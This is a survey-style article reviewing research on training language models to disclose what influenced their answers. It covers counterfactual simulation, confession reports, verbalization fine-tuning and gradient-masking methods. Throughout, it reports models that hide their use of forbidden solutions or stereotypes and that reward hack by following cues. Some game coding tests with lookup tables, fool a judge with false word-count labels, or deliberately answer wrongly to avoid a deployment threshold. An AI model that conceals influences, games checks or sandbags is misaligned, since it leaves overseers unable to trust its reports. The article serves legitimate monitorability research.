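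In explanation training, the model writes several candidate rules for how it handles a type of request, and each rule is rewarded for fitting a response the model has already given. With this training, the score of a separate auditor model that uses the rules to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training keeps the rule fixed and rewards responses that fit it. The failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, then fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

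Both results are useful, but only the first makes the explanation a better account of existing behaviour. A developer who sees a simulator's accuracy rise should check whether training also changed the answers. Hase and Potts's answer-only simulator helps with this, but comparing the answers directly is simpler.

Pres and colleagues also tested explanation training on a task where the right explanation was known. They trained a model to produce flips of named coins with different biases, then rewarded it for stating probabilities of heads that agreed with its own flips. For ten coins whose biases it had never had to state in training, the R² between its stated probabilities and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training a model on the true biases of the other 90 coins worked about as well, giving an R² of 0.62.

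### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

Step 4 is the main difference between Counterfactual Simulation Training and ordinary reinforcement learning. To measure its effect, Hase and Potts used two methods to train gpt-oss-120b on MMLU questions that contained cues, with the same simulator for both. The first method used one chain of thought per question, with failures rewritten, and the second used eight per question, with no rewriting.

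| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | About 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on cues not used in training | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length of the chain of thought (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen admissions that the model already writes, which may be rare, whereas rewriting supplies one almost every time. Longer chains of thought also seem to disclose more, so reinforcement learning favours length along with disclosure. Rewriting can add the missing admission without adding much else, which probably explains the difference in length.

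The researchers gave reinforcement learning an advantage in the comparison by choosing the simulator setup that suited it best. But rewriting depends on someone knowing what a good explanation should say. For cues, the prompt can describe this, and nearly all the rewrites succeed. In the general setting, only 70% to 80% succeed after ten attempts, so Hase and Potts combine rewriting with 16 samples there.

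Rewriting also makes it easier to teach a stock phrase, since every rewritten example follows the same plan. The result on new cues is some evidence that the model didn't just learn one. These cues included a desperate plea from someone about to lose their job and an answer from a Ouija board, neither of which resembles an answer key. But all of them recommend a particular answer, so a model could learn to look for any such recommendation.

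### Where the training does not carry over

Cues that argue against an answer show this limit. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four of them, including a comment that marks one option as incorrect. These cues changed its answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues in favour of an answer (22%). But training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, while it rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour.

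The test used the same four cues as the training, so unfamiliar cues cannot explain the failure. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but did not generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this with earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly, but that can only be part of the explanation, because the model processed the cues well enough to change its answers. The result is especially odd because every question had two options, so an argument against A was in effect an argument for B.

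They also found that a model that had learned to admit when it followed an answer key did not give more predictive explanations of ordinary judgments, and that training on ordinary judgments did not teach a model to disclose cues.

Newer evidence suggests that some transfer is possible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the results of many counterfactual experiments to train models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both trained models then did substantially better than the original model at predicting the effect of planted hints, which their training had left out. But as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the models had to predict the effect of an edit that someone else specified. Cheah and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognize an influence when asked about it and still not mention it in an explanation.

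### Explaining a reward model

Counterfactual feedback can also train one model to explain another. Reward models score language models' responses during reinforcement learning, but most output only a number. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to describe what a reward model favours. Given two responses and told which scored higher, the explainer lists behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

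The explainer first learns the format from examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and another language model edits the responses to test each proposal:

- It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall.

A behaviour joins the preferred list for that pair if both scores move as expected, and the rejected list otherwise. Preference optimization then trains the explainer to favour preferred lists over rejected ones. The reward model doesn't change, so better results must come from the explanations or the edits.

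The table shows how often a proposed behaviour passed both tests on 300 new pairs. The explainer is Qwen3-4B, and the baseline in the first column chooses from a fixed set of attributes.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer before preference optimization | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
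| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The training helped in every case and made the small explainer better than GPT-4o, which had supplied its first examples. More than half of the explainer's proposals still failed, even though the test is lenient. A score change of any size counts, so about 25% of proposals would pass if the edits moved the scores up or down at random.

He and colleagues also report that a judge could use a single proposed behaviour to pick the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time for FsfairX, up from 73.6% before preference optimization. This number is less informative than it looks because of a problem Hase and colleagues described in 2020. The explainer knows which response scored higher, and any accurate description of that response lets the judge identify it. "Mentions cheetahs first" could identify the right response even if the order of the animals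 had no effect on the reward model's score.

The edits can also give misleading results. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring response is that it has four. One proposed behaviour was describing the object's physical structure. Adding such a description to the wrong response raised its score by 5.7, while removing it from the right response lowered the score by only 0.7. It would be hard to describe a MacBook accurately without casting doubt on the four legs, so much of the increase may have come from correcting the error. The editing instructions forbid such corrections, and two language-model judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, but a small change in content can still have a large effect on the score.

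The reward also does not require complete explanations. The explainer gets credit for each behaviour it lists that matters, and no penalty for omissions. If a reward model gives higher scores for both bullet points and length, a list that includes only bullet points can pass every test. Testing for completeness would require removing all the listed behaviours at once and checking whether the difference in score disappears.

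Incomplete lists can still help improve a reward model. He and colleagues collected behaviours, such as padding and needlessly formal wording, that had passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. They then trained the reward model to prefer good responses over worse responses that had these behaviours added. RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

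## Penalizing reliance that the explanation hides

Cheah and colleagues could reward disclosure because they knew which cues had changed the answer. An ordinary reward model is given only the prompt and the response. If the prompt forbids the use of some information, the reward model can lower the score of a response that discloses using it, but a response that uses it without saying so looks like one that followed the prompt.

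In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) measured this incentive on maths problems. Each prompt contained a worked solution and an instruction not to use it. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer that admitted using the solution, and a correct answer that didn't mention it. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct answer without the admission highest and the wrong answer lowest. When the researchers left out the instruction, both correct answers scored highly. So the instruction meant to stop the model from using the solution also gave it an incentive to hide that it had.

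### Two tests of hidden use

Ferreira and colleagues built two tasks that involve information the model is forbidden to use. In Math Book, the prompt lists three algebra problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. In BiasQA, the model fills in a pronoun in a sentence about a worker and a client or patient, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about the worker's profession.

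To measure reliance, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers. In one Math Book problem, a doctor gives Roy five tablets and tells him to take one every 15 minutes. Without the solution, Llama 3.1 8B multiplied five by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution in the prompt, it listed the times of the tablets from 0 to 60 minutes, as the solution does, and answered 60, presenting this as its own reasoning.

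The researchers then sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, so any change comes from the reward model's scoring. The table gives the results for the larger of their two reward models.

| | One random response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct with the solution available | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
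| Math Book: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answer with the profession given | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: same answer without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, accuracy rose by 18 points while admissions became even rarer. But accuracy without the solution rose by 22 points, so most of the gain probably came from picking better answers in general. The fall in admissions is also within the variation between the three runs. The model almost never admitted using the solution, but these results don't show that selection made it rely on the solution more.

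The BiasQA results are better evidence of that. The effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions of this influence rose by only 7 points. The reward model favoured responses that used the stereotype, including many that didn't mention it.

### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model the information it lacks:

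1. Sample a response to the full prompt.
2. Remove the forbidden information from the prompt and sample another response.
3. Compare the two answers. If they differ, append a disclosure to the first response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
4. Have the reward model score the first response with the disclosure attached.
5. Use the scores to choose the best of 16 responses, or to build pairs for preference optimization from the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten.

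The reward model needs no retraining, and the added sentence is only there for scoring.

The researchers tried two rules for step 3. Variant D adds the disclosure whenever the answers differ. Variant C adds it only if the forbidden information favours the first answer (the correct solution or the stereotyped pronoun) but not the second. Variant D needs no labels, but it also flags wrong answers that happen to differ. Even variant C makes mistakes, because both responses are random samples. If a model solves a problem half the time whether or not it can see the solution, variant C will wrongly flag half of its correct answers.

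With best-of-16 selection, variant C closed 41% of Math Book's gap between accuracy with and without the solution, and 71% of the corresponding gap in BiasQA. Variant D closed only 9% and 32%. A smaller Llama model also responded much better to variant C than to variant D. When the researchers attached the disclosure to every response, the gaps barely changed, so the benefit came from attaching it to the right ones.

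The next table shows the results after preference optimization. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer follows the forbidden information, the answer changes when that information is removed, and the explanation doesn't disclose its use. "Single" means the model's most probable response, and "majority" means the most common result among 16 samples.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
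|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Smaller reward model, text only | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| The same, variant D | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, variant C | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Larger reward model, text only | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| The same, variant D | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| The same, variant C | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

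In BiasQA, the disclosures cut unfaithful explanations by more than a third in every comparison. In Math Book they had little effect, and with the larger reward model, variant D did slightly worse than no disclosure. By the majority measure, every trained model gave more unfaithful explanations in Math Book than the untrained model.

The reward model's preferences probably explain the difference. In the test with 200 prompts, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one even when the correct one included a disclosure that it broke the rule. A disclosure can therefore lower a copied solution's score without dropping it below a wrong answer's. In BiasQA, either pronoun is acceptable, so a small penalty can change which response scores higher.

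The BiasQA percentages are less certain. The language model used to detect admissions matched human labels on 95% of a Math Book sample but only 79% of a BiasQA sample. It tended to flag admissions that weren't there, so the true share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA may be higher.

There is also little evidence yet that the training carries over to new tasks. Ferreira and colleagues gave the Math Book models questions about software, again with solutions in the prompt. Variant C narrowed the accuracy gap by about two points in three of four comparisons, while admissions stayed about as rare as before.

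The method appends the same disclosure whether or not the explanation already contains an admission, so it penalizes use of the information rather than concealment. With variant C and best-of-16 selection, reliance fell in both tasks but admission rates hardly changed. In the problem about Roy's tablets, for example, the model trained with variant C no longer gave the solution's answer of 60 minutes. It added up the tablet times, but its reasoning became confused and it answered 90.

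### What each kind of penalty encourages

An invented example shows how these penalties differ. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and each penalty is 0.5 points. A model is correct 90% of the time if it uses a forbidden solution and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The table gives the average reward for four behaviours, assuming for now that the developer can always tell whether the model used the solution. In a false admission, the model claims to have used the solution when it didn't.

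| Behaviour | Text only: penalty for any admission | Penalty for use | Penalty for hidden use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used and admitted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Used and hidden | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Not used | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Not used but falsely admitted | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the reward depends only on the text, the model does best by using the solution and hiding it. A penalty for use makes it best not to use the solution. But a model that uses it anyway gets 0.4 whether or not it admits this, so the penalty removes the reason to hide without adding a reason to disclose. (Ferreira and colleagues' reward model also reads the explanation itself, so it would probably lower the score for a false admission too.)

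Penalizing only hidden use encourages the model to use the solution and say so. The explanation is then more complete, but the model breaks the instruction every time. This may be acceptable if the cue is harmless and the developer mainly wants to know when the model uses it. But if the cue is a loan applicant's sex, it is not enough for the model to disclose honestly that it discriminated.

A penalty for use also needs a better test than a penalty for hidden use. If the test catches a share *d* of the cases in which the model used the solution without admitting it, hidden use earns 0.9 − 0.5*d* on average. Honest work earns 0.6, so under a penalty for use, the test has to catch more than 60% of these cases to make hidden use the worse choice. Under a penalty for hidden use, the model can earn 0.9 by admitting that it used the solution, so any chance of being caught makes admission the better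 choice.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the test sometimes flags a model that didn't use the solution, a penalty for hidden use makes it safest for the model to always say it used the solution. The developer can prevent this by also penalizing false admissions, which makes the method similar to Cheah and colleagues' reward for agreement between what influenced the answer and what the explanation mentions.

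A developer might penalize use by 0.5 and concealment by another 0.5. With a perfect test, honest work then earns 0.6, admitted use 0.4 and hidden use −0.1, which is the right order. But the test may miss hidden use, while an admission always reveals it. If the test catches less than half of hidden use, hiding earns more than 0.4 on average and is again better than admitting. A developer with a weak test therefore has to choose between discouraging use and encouraging admissions, unless the two can be rewarded separately.

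### Teaching admission before reinforcement learning

Removing the penalty for admitting what influenced an answer does not make a model start admitting it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model could have disclosed its reliance on hints without losing reward, but it rarely did, much as Chen and colleagues had found with other models.

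Turpin and colleagues deliberately used a flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, the prompt contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that suggested a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by giving that answer. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. They wanted the model to disclose the hack in its chain of thought so that a reader could detect the flaw.

Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, teaches this before reinforcement learning begins:

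1. Run the model on exam questions with and without a cue.
2. If the cue changed the answer and the chain of thought didn't admit it, take the reasoning that the model wrote without the cue. Have a stronger model edit it as little as possible so that it attributes the cued answer to the cue.
3. If the cue changed the answer and the model already admitted it, keep the response as it is. Llama almost never did this, so nearly all the admissions came from the editor.
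4. If the cue had no effect, pair the prompt containing the cue with the reasoning from the prompt without it.
5. Fine-tune the model on these examples, along with some ordinary questions.

The edits start from reasoning the model wrote without the cue, because seeing a cue often distorts the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had argued that a state law was unconstitutional and chosen C. The edited version keeps much of the legal argument, but the final answer is B because of "the earlier indication toward option B".

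The researchers taught the model to admit the influence of two cues, then used seven in reinforcement learning. They compared it with an untreated model and with one that had learned to ignore cues. Their main measure is the share of all responses that are undetected hacks:

undetected hacks = share of answers influenced by a cue × (1 − share of those influences admitted)

The table shows averages for the five cues that were new in reinforcement learning.

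| Preparation | Influences admitted, before RL | Influences admitted, after RL | Undetected hacks, before RL | Undetected hacks, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning (RL), the model trained to ignore cues looked best, because cues seldom influenced it. But during RL, the flawed reward led all three models to follow the cues almost every time. Training a model to ignore cues conflicts with that reward, while training it to admit their influence does not. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already admits some hacks can more easily learn to hack by reasoning openly about the cue.

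The result was weaker for three cues that the researchers left out of reinforcement learning in a second experiment. The model prepared with verbalization fine-tuning disclosed 74% of these cues' influences. Undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% of the untreated model's.

The 94% may partly reflect the model claiming influences that didn't exist. Before reinforcement learning, when a new cue had no influence, the model correctly claimed none 97% of the time. Turpin and colleagues then tracked balanced accuracy, the average of this rate and the share of real influences admitted. It rose from 68% to a peak of 77%, but fell to 57% as the model began to claim an influence almost every time. If the model was admitting 94% of real influences by then, it was also claiming an influence in about 80% of the cases without one.

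In this experiment, a model that always admits to being influenced by a cue is nearly always right, because by the end of training the cues decide almost every answer. Ordinary training data would contain many more cues that don't affect the answer, so Turpin and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller there, but they did not test this.

The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often included both the cued answer and the one that the model's own analysis supported. Later ones tended to be closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which leaves out what the model would have answered without the hint. The judge still counted these ambiguous statements as admissions, although it rejected explanations that mentioned a cue only after an independent analysis.

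Verbalization fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model got 63% of questions without cues right, compared with 65% for the model without this fine-tuning. But Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, where a model has to reason its way to an exploit, practice in writing about hacks might lead it to find more of them.

It is also unclear whether the model would keep making these admissions if a reward model read them. Turpin and colleagues' reward ignored the chain of thought, so admissions didn't lower it. With a reward model that sees only the text, like the one in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, each admission of forbidden use could lower the score. Ferreira and colleagues themselves point out that later training without a check on faithfulness could undo what earlier training taught. They also suggest that the two methods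 could work well together.

The more recent *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four models learned to exploit coding tests even when told not to. The instruction delayed and reduced the behaviour, but the models' reasoning often hid or disguised it. Reasoning could also fail to reveal hacks when the prompt didn't mention hacking and the training had no concealment objective. Developers therefore can't expect full disclosure just because the reward doesn't punish it.

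### A separate report with its own reward

Another way to protect admissions is to move them out of the answer. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user as usual, then receives a request for a "confession". This report has three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
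- an assessment of whether it met each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score affects only the confession's reward. The answer's reward stays the same, even if the confession reports that the model cheated.

In the invented example, a model that used the forbidden solution keeps its 0.9 reward and can earn a further reward for admitting it. A single combined reward could not do this if it also penalized use, because the admission would trigger the penalty. But confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it," as OpenAI writes, so the confession does nothing to discourage the model from using the solution.

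The judge can still make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth will usually be easier than deceiving the judge. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, an honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should be likely to do so, because the model can point to the code that fools the tests, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole program for hidden ones.

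In one experiment that supports the argument, researchers asked a model for letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A judge that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, which fooled the judge more and more often. But its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure. This is a favourable case for the argument, because wrong word counts are easy to check once the model has pointed them out.

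### What confessions miss

OpenAI reports a false-negative probability of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and describes a false negative as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing. Read literally, this is a share of all responses rather than of violations. The model would then have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if half the responses broke an instruction, and 44% if a tenth did. Comparing the 4.4% with a disclosure rate from a cue test therefore requires knowing how often the model misbehaved.

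According to OpenAI, most of the missed violations happened because unclear instructions confused the model or because it hadn't detected its mistake. To fix these, training would have to make the model better at checking its work, since it cannot report a mistake it hasn't detected.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, the model was more likely to say clearly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, rather than say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely made false confessions even before training.

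Results appeared to get worse on one test, which checked whether the model deliberately gave wrong answers after being told "If the model scores above 50% we will not deploy it". In most of the apparent failures, the model confessed that its answers were wrong but did not say that it had been trying to stay below the threshold. A complete explanation is supposed to include that reason.

Confessions were also weaker in tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many of these tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues note that these tests don't fit confessions well, because following a hint isn't necessarily a violation.

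A deeper reason may be that the judge can't check every admission, although the argument that honesty is easier assumes it can. A model that cheated on a coding test can quote the code, but a model that switched from B to C because of a professor's opinion has nothing similar to show. The judge can't easily tell a true account of the influence from a plausible denial. Rerunning the model without the opinion, as Ferreira and colleagues do with forbidden information, would give the judge something to check, but it would take an extra run for each answer, and the developer would have to know what to remove.

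That last requirement is a problem for confessions too. Barak and colleagues write that a model might answer developers' questions honestly but not "questions we did not know to ask for". A chain of thought has no fixed format, so it can reveal an influence nobody had thought of. However, confessions still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought. The judge also needs no labels showing whether the model complied, so developers can add confession training to ordinary tasks instead of relying on special tests of honesty.

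Some evidence suggests that learning to admit one kind of fault can help models admit others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The answers identified which models had such an objective with an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0 for a baseline model that lied under the same questioning. But the questioner asked directly about objectives, and a model that answers honestly when asked may still not volunteer the information.

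### Separate rewards but shared parameters

Confession training rewards the answer and the report separately, but both come from the same parameters, so training the report could change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model answers. Because training the adapter cannot affect the main model's behaviour, it cannot produce the ambiguity in Hase and Potts's example of the professor, where the model may have learned a new way of deferring to him instead of learning to report an old habit.

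A model may also be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, after training them on documents that described what the grader rewards. The later version's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

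The experiment did not involve confessions, but the same could happen with any report that a model learns to write for a reward. A developer could test for it by taking a model already trained to confess, giving it documents stating that nobody grades its confessions, and checking whether it still admits violations that the developer can verify independently.

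## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

To reward disclosure or penalize hidden reliance, a developer must first find out what influenced each answer. Another approach keeps the reward the same and changes what the training update can reinforce, so that the model learns to pass information from the prompt to the answer through its written reasoning. Lei and colleagues did something similar for highlights by letting the predictor see only the selected words. This is harder with a chain of thought because a language model can normally still read the whole prompt when it writes its answer.

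Jia, Benton and Easley take this approach in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and define three properties of faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency means that H(A | C) is low. Anyone who knows the reasoning can be fairly sure of the answer.
- Completeness means that I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Anyone who knows the reasoning learns almost nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt.
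- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning can change the answer.

H is entropy, as in Yu and colleagues' condition on the complement. I is mutual information, which here is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning but disappears after reading the prompt too:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Suppose a model has to multiply 6 by 7, and half the prompts add that a professor guessed 40. The model always writes "I need to multiply six by seven", then answers 42 without the hint and 40 with it. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which answer follows, so H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, is 1 bit. Seeing the prompt too would remove that uncertainty, so I(P; A | C) is also 1 bit. If the model instead wrote "I'll go with the professor's 40" whenever it saw the hint,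 the reasoning would determine the answer and I(P; A | C) would be 0.

But it would also be 0 if the model wrote "6 × 7 = 40" whenever it saw the hint and never mentioned the professor. So an explanation can be complete by this definition and still leave out something that influenced the answer. The definition rules out influences that bypass the reasoning, but not influences that shape the reasoning without being mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava found that professors' hints often influence the reasoning in this second way.

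Necessity doesn't close this gap. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave language models hard tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from patient records. They looked at cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. To estimate the influence of one item in the record, they compared accuracy with and without it:

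minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the item − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the item

If accuracy is 50% when the record states the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The actual figures were at least 19% for sex and 24% for a clinical attribute, and the reasoning almost never mentioned either. A model might need its reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units but consider another attribute only as it answers, which would violate completeness. However, Bürger and colleagues also report unmentioned influences that the model could not process separately from its reasoning. Like the false multiplication, these could leave I(P; A | C) at zero.

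### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues use a form of GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They sample and score the responses as usual and change only the update that follows. In a language model, attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, so the answer can take information from the prompt directly as well as from the reasoning. Each of their four methods makes it harder for training to strengthen that direct route:

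- The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while the update recomputes the answer's probability. The update then has to make the answer likely from the reasoning. A drawback is that the model could see the prompt when it first produced the answer, so the two computations no longer match.
- The gradient mask computes the probability as usual, but stops the training signal from flowing back through the attention between answer and prompt.
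- Reasoning-only gradients also leave the probability unchanged, but let only the computation at the reasoning tokens adjust the parameters.
- Adversarial perturbation, which the paper calls FACT, slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to increase the training loss. The update then trains the model with the disturbance in place, which discourages it from relying on the disturbed features.

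None of the methods needs a simulator, a judge or a list of cues, but they have drawbacks. The masks don't work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. In the table, *s* is the length of the sequence, *p* the length of the prompt, *h* the number of attention heads, *L* the number of layers, *d* the width of the model's representations and *ℓ* the layer where the disturbance is added.

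| Method | Works with FlashAttention? | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | No | *s*²*hL* | *s*²*hL* |
| Gradient mask | No | *s*²*hL* | *s*²*hL* |
| Reasoning-only gradients | Yes | *sd*²*L* | *sdL* |
| Adversarial perturbation | Yes | (*L* − *ℓ*)*sd*² | *pd* |

Doubling the length of the text quadruples the computational overhead of a mask but only doubles that of reasoning-only gradients. In the arithmetic experiment below, the prompt and response together were limited to 1,024 tokens. In the mathematics experiment the limit was 11,024, which makes a mask's overhead up to 116 times as large per head and layer. The researchers left both masks out of that experiment.

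### Shortcuts that continued but became visible

For the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on multiplication and division. Each prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, so the model could reach 75% accuracy without doing any arithmetic. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought its accuracy to about 75%. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

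All four methods made the hinted number appear in the reasoning much more often. Most still levelled off near 75% accuracy, which is what the model would score if it kept following the hints. Only reasoning-only gradients substantially raised accuracy on prompts with wrong hints.

The appearance of the number is weak evidence of disclosure, though. Most of the hints were right, so a model that ignored the professor and did the calculation correctly would usually write the same number. The researchers therefore also changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

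balance = (effect of changing the reasoning − effect of changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two effects)

Ordinary training pushed this balance further and further below zero, which means the prompt affected the answer directly more than the reasoning did. With reasoning-only gradients and the two masks, the balance stayed near or above zero. Adversarial perturbation helped less consistently. This is better evidence that the route had changed, but a balance near zero still means the prompt's direct effect was about as large as the effect of the reasoning.

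In the code experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed the tests that determined the reward, so a model could pass by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. None of the methods stopped the 4-billion-parameter model from gaming the tests. Under every method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

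After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup table. The gradient mask failed in the same way at both model sizes. Reasoning-only gradients, the update mask and adversarial perturbation all made the table appear in the reasoning much more often. Reasoning-only gradients did so most reliably, and a language-model judge found nearly complete disclosure when the model had gamed the tests.

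With all three successful methods, the model in the paper's printed example lists supposed faults in the program, announces a corrected version and then writes out the lookup table. A reader can see the trick, but the model presents it as a repair. The same table appears in the final code, so someone who checks that code gains little from also seeing it in the reasoning. Drafting the answer in the reasoning is enough to satisfy both sufficiency and completeness as Jia and colleagues define them.

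The mathematics experiment is a better test of whether the effect carries over, because the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on problems without hints and only then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared only ordinary training and reasoning-only gradients. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary training, however, the model became less and less likely to disclose the hints it followed. With reasoning-only gradients, explicit disclosure held steady and implicit disclosure rose to about 90%.

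### Checking the measures

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work without a planted hint. For sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate model and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they measure how sensitive the answer's loss is to each token:

direct effect = sensitivity to the prompt tokens ÷ sensitivity to all tokens

necessity = sensitivity to the reasoning tokens ÷ sensitivity to all tokens

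They also have a version of each that blocks attention to the prompt or to the reasoning and measures how far the answer's probabilities shift.

To validate these measures, the researchers took difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B, but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the uncertainty measure and both sensitivity measures. But it scored as less faithful on the necessity measure based on blocking attention, because removing the reasoning shifted its answers less.

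This is a weak validation. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so a measure unrelated to disclosure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The two sensitivity measures aren't independent, since both are shares of the same total. They also add up sensitivity over tokens, so longer reasoning could raise the necessity score without any change in how the model uses that reasoning.

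The completeness measure based on blocking attention becomes unstable when the model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. If the model is certain when the prompt is visible, the measure equals the negative logarithm of the answer's probability when the prompt is hidden. If that probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, the measure rises from 4.6 to 6.9, even though the answer is very unlikely in both cases.

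### Whether ordinary training makes reasoning less open

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, got a more favourable result with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. A monitor then read the models' reasoning in tests that mostly involved hints. Their score is the square of the G-mean, Hase and Potts's measure of how well a monitor detects real influences without raising false alarms. The table shows the best gain in the first 300 training steps and any later change from that peak.

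| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

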